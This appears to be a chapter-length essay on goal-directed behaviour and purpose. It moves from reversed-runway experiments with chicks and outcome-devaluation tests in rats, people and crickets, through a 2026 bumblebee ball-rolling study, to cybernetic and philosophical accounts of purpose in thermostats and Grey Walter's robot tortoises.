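Some of the reversed-cup chicks that saw only the cup move ran so fast that they slipped and fell, so sluggishness does not explain their failure. The cup's movement alone does not explain it either, since the chicks whose cup moved half as far nearly always caught it.

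The last column comes from ten extra trials on the final day, when Hershberger switched the motor off and put the cup 53 cm away. Nearly every chick walked straight to it. So the chicks in the reversed groups were hungry enough and could walk well enough to reach the food. They had not learned a general rule of walking away from food, or they would have failed these trials. They did better in a normal runway that was new to them than in the reversed one where they had practised for ten days.

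Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose which object to approach but not which muscles to use, because the distance it sees to the object directly controls its legs. Reversing the feedback creates a runaway loop, like the one with the swapped blanket controls.

Some of the chicks did better than this conclusion suggests. When only the cup moved, the chicks could use a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked where they and the cup would meet. All but one of these chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat, and at some point did this four times in a row from the furthest starting point. This is quite like Romeo going round the wall. But then every chick in the group got worse, turning towards the cup too early and then chasing it away. Hershberger describes chicks strolling away from the cup and pecking at the wall, then suddenly wheeling round and lunging at the cup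 as though it were prey.

A chick known as No. 3 succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, even though everything in view moved. It stood sideways with its neck stretched up, looking at a piece of tape above the cup, and sidestepped to the left until the tape was directly in front. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it looked down too soon or too late, it chased the cup as the other chicks did, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger compares it to a typist who types well on a mislabeled keyboard as long as they don't look down.

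Chick No. 3 probably found its sidestep by trial and error, the third grade of adjustment. It could use what it had learned only by not looking at the food, which suggests that seeing the cup triggered the approach and overrode whatever else the chick had learned.

### Rotated eyes and inverting lenses

Earlier experimenters had produced similar runaway behaviour, usually by altering the animal's body. In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. The frogs would lunge downwards at a lure held above them, and the animals did not learn to correct the mistake. People can learn to correct such mistakes. For about a week in the 1890s, George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. He reached in the wrong direction at first, but by the end he could get about fairly well.

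The chicks had much less practice than Stratton. Those in the least successful group averaged 0.87 minutes on each of 100 trials, or about 87 minutes in total, while Stratton wore his lenses through his waking hours. Hershberger accepted that a system able to reorganise itself, like Ross Ashby's machine that recovers from reversed connections, could in principle overcome the reversal. He saw no sign of this in the chicks, but their failure shows only that they did not adapt quickly.

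### Knowing what an action does

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson used results like these to argue about when psychologists should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. They set the two conditions of the fourth grade of adjustment, that the animal knows what its action brings and that it wants that outcome. *GOALIATH*, which presents a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion, and suggests that even they include some unnecessary theoretical assumptions.

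Hershberger's chicks seem to fail the first condition. They had learned that the cup meant food, and chicks are attracted to the sight of things that mean food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. Ordinarily this attraction takes the chick to the food, so the chick seems to know what walking will achieve. In the reversed runway, the attraction continued even though walking towards the cup increased the chick's distance from it.

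The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks got food in roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching the cup works. Many people keep fishing even though they succeed less often than that.

The arithmetic counts against this defence. Because the cup moved twice as far as the chick, approaching it never brought a chick closer to it, apart from any brief lag in the machinery. Almost all of that 30 per cent must therefore have come from walking away, so the chicks had little reason to connect approaching the cup with getting food.

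Allen and Bekoff had also suggested that such animals may not notice that holding back works better. Heyes and Dickinson replied that their pigeon did experience this, since the food it got by holding back started it pecking again. The chicks that learned to use the tape and then lost the skill may have gone through something similar, since each success gave them another meal from the cup and may have made the cup harder to turn away from. Hershberger's own explanation is that the tape and the cup both attracted the chick, which wavered where the two attractions balanced.

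Allen and Bekoff also argued that an action can come from beliefs and desires without being a sensible way to satisfy those desires. A man who believes he is about to give a speech may sweat because of that belief, although sweating does nothing to help him. Similarly, a chick might run because it believes there is food in the cup and wants it. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that this can happen, but asked how anyone could tell such a response from one with no belief behind it. They wanted clear conditions for rejecting explanations by belief and desire because people so readily attribute beliefs and desires, even to a sunflower that turns towards the light.

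So the reversed runway is evidence only about the chick's approach to food. The same chick might meet both conditions in other actions.

### Making the food unwanted

A rat that presses a lever for food could be as ignorant of what its action does as the chicks were. Food may just have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is there. Outcome devaluation can test for this.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on different days, and in another they alternated within each session. They then made some rats averse to the food they had pressed for and others averse to the second food. The usual way to create such an aversion is to let a rat eat the food and then make the rat feel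 sick with an injection of lithium chloride.

Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had learned an aversion, so a general loss of appetite would not explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

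The last stage has to take place without food because otherwise the rats could learn from their mistakes. Suppose a habit of pressing has strength *H*, and each press moves it towards the value *r* of whatever the rat has just received:

new *H* = *H* + *a*(*r* − *H*)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the rat learns. The sickness comes when the rat is not pressing, so it leaves *H* unchanged. If the lever still produced the food, a rat that had come to dislike the food would get a negative *r* when it pressed and would soon press less, even if it knew nothing about the result beforehand. Without food, *r* is zero for every rat, so the habit should fade equally fast in both groups.

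A rat that knows what pressing does could instead use something like

value of pressing = *pu* − *c*

where *p* is how likely a press is to bring the food, *u* is how much the rat wants it, and *c* is the effort. Sickness lowers *u*. The rat can then press less from the start, because it combines its new dislike with what it already knew about the lever. Only this second account predicts the difference that Adams and Dickinson found.

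Dickinson and others ran a stricter test in 1996, using a single lever that rats could push left for one food and right for another. When the rats had an aversion to one food, they pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Merely linking the lever with the food could have made the lever itself less attractive, but it can't explain the difference between directions, because the lever looks the same whichever way a rat is about to push it. The rats must have learned which direction brought which food.

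A rat that passes the test meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions. Habit alone cannot explain the result, but the result does not show that the rat is conscious of wanting food or understands how the lever works. A few lines of code could multiply *p* by *u*. The result also does not show that the rat weighs its reasons, since it can pass without ever asking whether disgust is a good enough reason to stop. An experimenter could try a similar test on a language-model agent.

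### When a rat fails the test

A failure to adjust is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may not have changed what the rat wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry. Making them thirsty instead may not change their behaviour, but it does if they have previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. So a lack of change doesn't show that the rats aren't acting for the sake of the solution.

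Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found something similar when they made rats less hungry. The rats pressed just as much for food pellets as before, unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not very hungry. A rat apparently has to eat the pellets when it is less hungry to learn that they are worth less to it then.

Long practice can also make a rat fail to adjust. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 food rewards by pressing with rats that had earned 500. After Adams made the food unwanted, the less practised rats pressed less, but the more practised rats kept pressing as before, even though they would have refused to eat the pellets. With practice, pressing had changed from a goal-directed action into a habit.

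The change from goal-directed action to habit may never be all or nothing. The philosophy of action lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's 1985 conclusion that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological model". But they also quote a later passage in which he recalls that even in the early experiments some pressing continued regardless of the food's value, and that he and his colleagues had suspected it was habit. Many psychologists now think that two processes control such actions together, one using knowledge of the outcome and the other responding to cues, and that practice shifts the balance between them.

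But practice can make rats fail for another reason. Dickinson and colleagues also gave some rats extended training before making them less hungry. Eating pellets while less hungry had been enough to change the behaviour of less practised rats, but it did not change theirs. The researchers traced this to the large number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to how much they had pressed. When the rats ate more pellets while less hungry, they did adjust. These rats still seem to have been pressing for the pellets, but with an outdated idea of how much they would like them. This is less of a problem for Adams's result, because sickness had put his rats off the food itself.

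Habit formation depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of practice. A ratio schedule rewards an animal after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more rewards. An interval schedule rewards the first press after a certain time has passed, so extra presses in the meantime bring nothing. Rats on interval schedules tend to form habits more readily, perhaps because their rewards depend so little on how fast they press.

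Dickinson has suggested a related reason why practice has this effect. A rat that presses steadily all day often sees food follow pressing, but it rarely stops pressing and finds that no food comes. It may therefore lose track of the fact that pressing causes the food.

Klossek and colleagues tested this idea with preschool children in 2011. The children learned two actions, each of which played a different film clip. Some could choose between the actions throughout training, while others had only one available at a time. Each child then watched one of the clips until they tired of it. When both actions were available again, the children who had trained with a choice preferred the action that played the other clip, while the rest used both actions equally. Both groups had performed the actions equally often, so the amount of practice could not explain the difference.

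Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, offer a rival account in which habits are sequences of actions that the animal runs as a unit. A rat might choose the whole sequence for its result, then carry out each step without checking whether that result is still worth having. Failing the test would then show that the rat was not evaluating that particular step, but would leave open why it began the sequence. Similarly, someone who sets off for the shops might take the usual turning towards work.

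### Why people are harder to turn into creatures of habit

Psychologists have had trouble producing the effect of long practice in human volunteers. When de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), they knew of only one successful demonstration, published by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. The 2018 paper reports five new attempts, all of which failed.

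In one attempt, students at Cambridge learned to press a foot pedal when a white rectangle appeared on one side of a screen, to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to it. Anyone who kept pressing the pedal for that side would therefore be acting from habit. The extra training did not make students more likely to keep pressing.

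Two of the other attempts copied Tricomi's experiment. People pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, one for each of two patterns on a screen. They trained for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. In the first of these experiments, the one-day group had pressed an average of 1,897 times and the three-day group 8,642 times. During the test, the researchers measured how much each person's rate of pressing had changed since training:

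| Training | Change for the snack they still wanted | Change for the snack they had eaten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.42 presses a second | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| Three days | +0.44 presses a second | −0.40 | 0.84 |

If three days of practice had created a habit, the difference in the last column should have been smaller for the three-day group. It was slightly larger, but not by a meaningful amount.

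The second replication, in the Netherlands, ended with an extra test under time pressure, which might have brought out habits. Each pattern appeared 27 times, for only 0.8 seconds each time. People averaged about 22 presses for the snack they still wanted and fewer than three for the other, and the amount of training again made no difference. But those who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to. An action can apparently start to feel more automatic while still depending on what the person wants.

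De Wit and colleagues reminded people at the start of each day that they could stop pressing if they did not want more snacks, a difference from the original experiment that they say might matter. Tricomi gave this instruction only on the first day, so her three-day group had last heard it two days before the test, while her one-day group heard it on the day of the test. The reminders might have prevented habits in the new experiments, but the original result might equally have come from people forgetting the instruction.

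Four laboratories later collaborated on another, preregistered attempt and found no overall effect of the amount of training. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, likewise concludes that the finding that habits persist after they stop serving a goal does not reliably carry over from laboratory animals to people in everyday life.

These results don't rule out habits in people. Pressing a key for three days is far less practice than driving the same route for years, and laboratory volunteers expect the experimenter to change something. They can also follow instructions, while a rat has to learn about every change through experience.

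Even when a person carries on after the outcome has lost its value, the test can't show whether the habit is unusually strong or the person's knowledge and desires have unusually weak control over what they do. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do poorly on these tests, and psychologists have taken this as a sign that they form habits too easily. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour weak control as the explanation, because if practice hardly changes how healthy people do on the tests, the tests are probably poor at measuring the strength of habits.

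A person might also have a goal that the experimenter missed. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a task in which people's responses had seemed habitual. It used other tests and found that people knew enough about the outcomes that they could have used that knowledge to choose their responses.

### Devaluation in an insect

In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues reported a devaluation test on crickets. Thirsty crickets learned that an odour came with water. The researchers then let them drink as much as they wanted before testing their response to the odour. Crickets with only a little training no longer responded to it, while those with a lot of training still did.

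This looks much like Adams's result with rats, but the crickets had learned about a signal, not an action. During training, the water came with the odour whatever the cricket did. The less practised crickets' response depended on whether they wanted water, which is relevant to the desire condition, but it gives no evidence that they knew what their movements would achieve. Hershberger's chicks might have passed the same test, since a full chick would probably have stopped chasing the cup.

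To test both conditions in an insect, researchers would need to teach it two actions with different rewards. They might give it sugar water for pushing a small lever left and plain water for pushing it right, then let it drink plain water until it wanted no more. If it still pushed left but hardly ever pushed right when neither direction produced anything, it would have done what the rats did in 1996.

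## Bumblebees and the flower out of reach

More than a century ago, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of a group of chimpanzees and left boxes, poles and sticks lying around. After failing to grab the banana, the chimpanzees stacked the boxes, climbed up and took it.

A rat that passes the devaluation test has already earned food many times by pressing the lever. In Köhler's problem, by contrast, the animal has to get its food by a sequence of actions that has never brought food before. In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues at Finnish universities reported in *Science* that bumblebees can solve a miniature version of the problem, using a ball instead of a box.

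### The arena and the training

Bumblebees can normally fly to a flower, so the researchers needed a space where flying would not help. Prisco (2026), in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, describes a round arena about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high, too high for a bee standing on the floor to touch the ceiling. SRF's *Unterschätzte Insekten* adds that a bee could take off but could not hold itself steady enough to drink.

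The "flower" was a blue ring. In the test it was on the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor, each shaped to hold a small Styrofoam ball. To reach the flower, a bee had to roll the ball into the correct pit and climb on top.

The researchers gave three groups of bees different experiences beforehand. Bees with the full training first drank sugar solution from a flower on the floor, with the ball nearby. Then the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, so the bees had to push it off to drink. A second group encountered the flower but not the ball, and a third encountered neither.

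| Training | Drank from the blue flower | Met the ball | Pushed the ball off the flower to drink | Result with the flower on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 75% succeeded |
| Flower only | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| None | No | No | No | Failed |

Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes, according to the paper's dataset, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026).

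Bhambore says in Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* that a few of the bees that failed ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The researchers could not count this as a success and left it out of the paper. Any bumblebee can probably cling upside down, so this looks like a switch between built-in alternatives. Still, these bees were trying to reach the same flower by a different route, like the frog under James's jar.

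### Chance, play and steering by sight

Loukola concedes in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that bees might have solved this first task without understanding anything. Bumblebees like rolling balls even without a reward. A bee that was only playing might have rolled the ball under the flower by accident, noticed that the flower was now within reach, and climbed up.

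A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose a bee rolls the ball into one pit after another at random. There are four pits, so the chance that the ball has been in the correct one after *n* tries is

1 − (3/4)ⁿ

After five tries this is 76 per cent, about the success rate of the trained bees. The failure of the other two groups does not rule this out, because neither had encountered the ball before, and Loukola says bees need to get over their fear of new objects before they will use one.

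The researchers also noticed that successful bees moved in a more directed way than unsuccessful ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if every bee rolled its ball in a random direction, those whose balls happened to go straight to the flower would be more likely to succeed.

The later experiments were much harder to solve by accident. In one, a wall across the arena separated the flower from the ball. A bee had to find the flower, go to the ball, bring it through a small opening, put it in the pit under the flower and climb up. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees managed this. The wall was there to rule out steering by sight. It hid the flower, so a bee had to start moving the ball with nothing blue to aim at. Had the flower been in view, the bee could have pushed the ball towards the blue ring much as Rosenblueth's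 machine steers towards a light.

It is hard to say how many bees would get a ball through the opening just by playing, so a version of the experiment with several walls compared bees that had a flower in the last compartment with bees that had no flower anywhere. The difference between the two groups measures how much the flower mattered. KIJK's *Hommels gebruiken een balletje om bij hun suikershot te komen* reports that some bees rolled the ball even without a reward, but that bees with a flower to reach stopped rolling once they got to it. An animal that was only playing would have no reason to stop there.

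In the last experiment, the bees chose between two compartments after seeing which one had the flower. The researchers put the ball between the compartments, where a bee beside it could not see the flower, and ended the trial when the bee rolled the ball into either one. According to Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*, 23 of 30 bees chose the correct compartment. Bees rolling the ball at random would do that well only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so neither chance nor undirected play is a good explanation.

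Of the 23, 16 went directly to the correct side, so the other seven tried the wrong side first. Another seven bees finished in the wrong compartment. If all of those had gone straight there, 16 of the 30 bees first headed for the correct side and 14 for the wrong one, which is close to what chance would produce. The good overall result would then depend on the seven that turned back.

Some of the bees that finished in the wrong place may have set off in the right direction, in which case the first choices were better than that. But the seven may have turned back either because they remembered where the flower was or because they left the ball, looked into the compartment ahead and found no flower. The second explanation would mean that sight was still guiding them, with longer gaps between looks. The dataset records whether each bee inspected the compartments between moves, and includes the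 paths of the bees and the ball, so other researchers can check.

### What the bees had learned about the ball

In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". This is misleading unless "roll" means "roll under the flower", because bees with the full training had already moved the ball and got sugar for it. Elsewhere, the university's statement says only that nobody had trained the bees to move the ball underneath the flower.

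The researchers had taught the bees that the blue ring meant sugar, that the ball was harmless and would move, and that pushing it off a covered flower let them drink. They had not taught the bees to bring the ball to a flower, climb on it, or look for food on the ceiling, and the bees had no demonstrator. Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* describes an earlier experiment on which Loukola worked. In that experiment, bees learned to move a ball to a particular place for a reward, and those that had watched another bee do it learned more efficiently.

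In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, the psychologist Nichola Raihani accepts that the experiments are difficult to dismiss and that they challenge the idea that intelligence needs a big brain. But bees that hadn't been trained with the covered flower never solved the problem. Raihani infers that success depends on a learned link, "move ball=get food", and that bees cannot reason their way to the solution without it.

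Results from another puzzle support this. Bridges, Royka, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box that they could open only by moving an obstacle and then turning a lid. Moving the obstacle did not by itself bring food. Marshall (2024), in *Bumblebees use hive mind to teach each other how to solve puzzles*, reports that bees without a trained demonstrator never opened the box. To train the demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward after the first step. The bees that failed had never been rewarded for moving an object, unlike those that succeeded in 2026. But the two puzzles differ in other ways too, and the box may simply have been harder to open.

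The 2026 groups don't quite support Raihani's inference. The bees that failed had never pushed the ball off a flower, but they had also never encountered the ball, and either could explain the failure. The experiment needed a fourth group that drank from the flower and got used to rolling the ball, but never got food by moving it. If those bees solved the problem as often as the fully trained ones, bees would not need to have linked moving the ball with food to solve it. If they failed, Raihani would probably be right, although having less reason to touch the ball might also explain it.

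The learned link explains why the bees bothered with the ball, but not why they took it to the flower. In training, they got sugar by moving the ball away from the flower. A bee that simply repeated what had worked would roll the ball anywhere, or away from the blue ring if it could see the ring.

Needing such a link does not count against goal-directed action. A rat has to learn what a lever does before it can press it to get food, and the pressing still counts as goal-directed. But the training does weaken the claim of insight, if insight means a solution that does not depend on earlier learning.

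### Bringing the ball along

There is a simpler explanation for where the ball ended up. A bee that has found the flower but can't reach it may wander off, come across the ball and start rolling it, because it enjoys rolling or has been rewarded for it before. The bee also remembers where the flower is and is drawn back there, bringing the ball along if it is still rolling it. In the same way, a dog that carries its toy to the kitchen at dinner time brings the toy to the food without intending to stand on it.

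Hiding the flower does not rule this out, since the explanation requires only that the bee remember where the flower was. The choice between two compartments does not rule it out either, because those trials ended when the ball entered a compartment. They tested whether the bee took the ball to the right place, not whether it meant to climb on it.

Lars Chittka, who worked on the honeybee comb review but not on this study, told Prisco that the bees were like a person who sees that a ceiling light bulb needs changing and fetches a ladder from another room. James Nieh, a biologist at the University of California San Diego, said that bees can remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it. Nieh's description fits the results closely. Chittka's comparison implies that bees fetch the ball because they need to be higher up, which the experiments have not yet shown.

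In the first two experiments the bees climbed onto the ball, which the dog never does with its toy. But a bee that arrives under a blue ring with a ball in front of it might climb whatever brings it closer. It could discover the ball's use at that moment instead of having it in mind on the way.

KIJK objects that the bees might also have followed a scent trail to the sugar, since bumblebees are very good at detecting faint chemical traces. NPR reports that the ring on the ceiling had no sugar water on it, although other accounts have the bees drinking from it. Even an empty ring might carry traces from a bee's own earlier visits. The researchers could check this by letting each bee find the flower in one arena and then testing the bee in a clean copy of that arena. Scent would explain how a bee found the place, but not why it arrived with a ball.

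### Which grade the bees reached

The trained bees reached at least the third grade of adjustment, change through trial and error. They had learned from experience that moving a ball could lead to food, and they used that action in a new arrangement while remembering where the flower was. An inherited routine would not explain this well, since bumblebees do not build platforms in nature.

The results make the fourth grade plausible but do not establish it, since they do not show that the bees brought the ball in order to reach the flower. Eva Ringler, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Bern who was not involved in the study, told SRF that closer investigation is needed into whether the bees really planned ahead. Tierwelt's *Hummeln lösen neue Aufgaben spontan* (2026), published in late November, still describes only the original experiments.

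Bhambore told Scientific American that the next step is to see whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one. A good test would use a large ball and a small one, both easy to roll. In training, each ball would cover the flower equally often, so bees would have found food by moving either one. The flower would then hang behind a wall at one of two heights. At the greater height, a bee could reach it only from the large ball. At the lower height, still out of reach from the floor, the large ball would not fit underneath, so the bee would need the small one.

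Bees that know what the ball is for should switch balls when the height of the flower changes, whereas bees that merely bring a ball along when they return to the flower should prefer the same ball at either height. Only the first ball each bee moves should count, because a bee that got the large ball stuck could learn from that.

The researchers could test whether the bees want the result by using a blue flower and a yellow one with differently flavoured sugar solutions. They would make one flavour unpleasant somewhere else, then hide one flower on each side of the arena. If bees then took the ball to the flower with the other flavour, that alone might mean only that one side had become less attractive, as an odour did for Mizunami's crickets once they had drunk enough. But if the same bees also picked the ball that suited the height of the flower, it would be hard to deny that they were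 choosing a means to something they wanted.

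## Thermostats, robot tortoises and the homeostat

Nobody can yet say what a bumblebee is trying to achieve when it rolls a ball towards a hidden flower, partly because nobody knows how its brain directs its movements. But engineers know what every part of a thermostat does, so if two people disagree about whether it has a purpose, they must disagree about what a purpose is.

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the sensor is warmer. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C on a winter day and then puts a lamp beside it, which warms the sensor by 5 degrees. If the room is at *T* degrees, the sensor is now at *T* + 5. The thermostat keeps the sensor close to 20, so

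*T* = 20 − 5 = 15

The room stays at 15 as long as the lamp is there. The thermostat never corrects the error because nothing in it measures the error. It controls the temperature of its own sensor, although its function is to control the temperature of the room. Thermostats work because the two temperatures are normally the same.

The feedback is working well. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room stays near 15 degrees. The lamp's warmth is another disturbance to the sensor, and the thermostat cancels it by letting the room cool. A person in the room would feel cold, look for a reason and move the lamp.

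Someone who saw only a thermometer on the far wall would conclude that the thermostat's target was 15. William Powers, whose control theory Hershberger tested on chicks, thought that psychologists often looked for control in the wrong place. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) lists four blunders that had held up the use of control theory in psychology. One was the failure to describe control from the behaving system's point of view, which for a thermostat means starting with the sensor.

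### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 paper was the most influential attempt to define purpose in a way that allowed machines to have it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues first distinguished active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. Their narrower term, "teleological", was more precise because it required negative feedback.

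This definition removed an old objection scientists had to talk of purpose, which was that it seemed to make a future event the cause of an earlier one. In a feedback system, the present error causes the adjustment. A homing torpedo turns left because of the signal reaching it now, even though the turn makes a later collision with the target more likely.

One of their examples makes the broader term, "purposeful", hard to apply consistently. They said a gun is not purposeful in itself, because reaching a goal is not part of how it works. But they also counted a machine as behaving purposefully, without feedback, if someone had set it to hit a shining object, even though it could not detect light. Such a machine seems no different from a gun that someone has aimed.

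The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's whole scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that they defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever something moves near it. He also complained that they never explained "correlation". If it means only that two things stand in some relation, almost any outcome will do. A car that runs out of petrol outside a church has reached a final condition with a definite position relative to the church, but nobody would call that the car's goal.

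Taylor's more serious objection was that we can't identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. For example, the thermostat beside the lamp keeps its sensor at 20 degrees, the room at 15 and the fuel bill down. We say it is failing only because we know that people buy thermostats to control the temperature of the room.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They also complained that he had offered no account of purpose of his own. He accepted this and supplied one, in which purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "belief" loosely, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair.

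According to Taylor, a thermostat has no purpose unless it has desires and beliefs, and Daniel Dennett has been willing to say it has simple beliefs. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to avoid such questions. They thought that scientists could study animals and machines by the same methods, and that no one had yet found a difference in kind between them.

An experimenter can answer part of Taylor's objection without knowing what anyone wanted the thermostat for. If the experimenter warms only the sensor, the room's temperature changes, but the sensor's soon returns to 20 degrees. The sensor's temperature also returns to 20 degrees if the experimenter opens a window. So the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature. By the same test, it doesn't control the fuel bill, because the bill rises when the window is open and nothing brings it down again.

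Putting the standard inside the system also helps explain how it can pursue a goal that doesn't exist. Someone may search a fridge for milk when there is none. The 1943 definition seems to require signals from the goal to guide the search, and the missing milk can't send any, but the person can still compare what they see with what they are looking for.

However, the experiment can't explain why the target is 20, since the thermostat would hold 10 or 30 just as well. Ferreira (2026) argues more generally in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has a target, but not how one possible target comes to matter more than another.

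In 1917, before cybernetics, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already linked purpose to thermostats and the governors that steady steam engines. But his *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* starts from a provisional definition that requires more than feedback, since an action must depend on its agreement with what the agent expects. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because it responds to the current temperature and has no expectations.

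### The marble in the bowl

Two other philosophers, R. B. Braithwaite in Britain and Ernest Nagel in the United States, tried to define goal-directed behaviour by its pattern. Braithwaite's central idea was plasticity. A system is more plastic the wider the range of conditions under which it reaches the same end. Nagel emphasised that the system must also persist, which means that when a disturbance pushes it off course, other changes inside it compensate.

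Neither idea involves feelings or future causes, and both fit Romeo and the frog under the jar. Unfortunately, they also seem to fit a marble in a bowl. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it comes back if flicked.

One response is to accept that the marble can be given a goal. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that an observer can ascribe a goal to any system in which many starting states lead to a few final ones. The marble qualifies because its resting position doesn't show where it started. The traces of its path have gone into heat in the bowl and the air, which we leave out when we describe the marble. But Samengo adds that people ascribe purposes only when doing so is an efficient way to predict what will happen. We can already predict what the marble will do simply and accurately from gravity and the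 shape of the bowl, so ascribing a goal would add nothing.

Nagel's way out was to require that the disturbance and the response to it be independent, in the sense that the laws of nature alone don't tie one to the other. If a marble of mass *m* is a small distance *x* from the bottom of a bowl of radius *R*, the force on it is about

*F* = −*mgx*/*R*

where *g* is the strength of gravity. Given the bowl, the displacement and the force can't come apart. In a heated room, they can. Someone can unplug the heater while the room is cold or run it while the room is hot, and cold brings on the heating only because an engineer wired the thermostat that way.

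This rules out the marble, but the result depends on what we treat as fixed. On a flat plate, moving the marble produces no force back towards the centre, so one could argue that the curve of the bowl is the marble's wiring. Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour separates the marble from the heater more clearly, because the marble gets all its energy from whoever lifted or flicked it, while the heater burns its own fuel.

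A thermostat has its own fuel, but it is not much more flexible than a marble. A small ridge will stop the marble short of the bottom, as the card stopped James's iron filings. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and does nothing else. It belongs to the lowest grade of adjustment, correction within one course of action. Something very like correction can happen without a sensor, as it does in the marble and in the spinal frog's springy muscles.

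### Walter's tortoises

The machines William Grey Walter built in the late 1940s could at least get round a ridge. Walter was a physiologist in Bristol who studied the brain's electrical activity. He suspected that rich behaviour depends less on how many parts a brain has than on how they connect, so he built robots with as few parts as possible. Boden reports in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that he made them from war-surplus items and bits of old alarm clocks.

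Walter's robots, which he called tortoises, had three wheels and a loose shell. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) describes their two senses, two motors and two "nerve cells", which were electronic valves. One sense was a light-sensitive cell that turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel pointed. The other was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell or a slope tilted it. These parts gave the tortoise four ways of moving.

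| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Runs towards the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell touches something | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | Pushes and turns by turns |

When a tortoise detected a lamp, its steering stopped where it was, usually at a slight angle, so the tortoise drifted off course until it no longer detected the lamp. The steering then started again and swept round until the tortoise detected the lamp from a better position. Each correction looked clumsy but improved the tortoise's aim. Close to the lamp, the light became too strong and the tortoise turned aside.

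When the tortoise hit an obstacle, the shell switch fed the output of the two valves back into their input, so they stopped amplifying the signal from the light cell and began to alternate about once a second. The tortoise butted, turned and recoiled, and did not respond to any lamp until it was free. Then it responded to light again and carried on. It could therefore reach a lamp on the far side of a box, although no part of it related the box to the lamp.

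Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* prints Walter's notes on how these four patterns combine. A tortoise that wandered among lightweight objects gradually pushed them aside, and sometimes seemed to have arranged them neatly against the wall. If it started halfway between two equal lamps, it did not get stuck, because its turning eye always met one before the other. *On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates* (2020) quotes Walter's 1950 remark that two tortoises with lights on their shells gave "an eerie expression of purposefulness".

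Walter's descriptions sometimes went further than his evidence. He photographed the tortoises in the dark with candles on their backs, so that each left a trail of light. Holland compared these trails with what Walter wrote. According to one caption, the tortoise circles a bright lamp because it seeks the best level of light. But the trail could equally have come from a tortoise that kept running at the lamp and losing sight of it, without the light ever being too bright for it.

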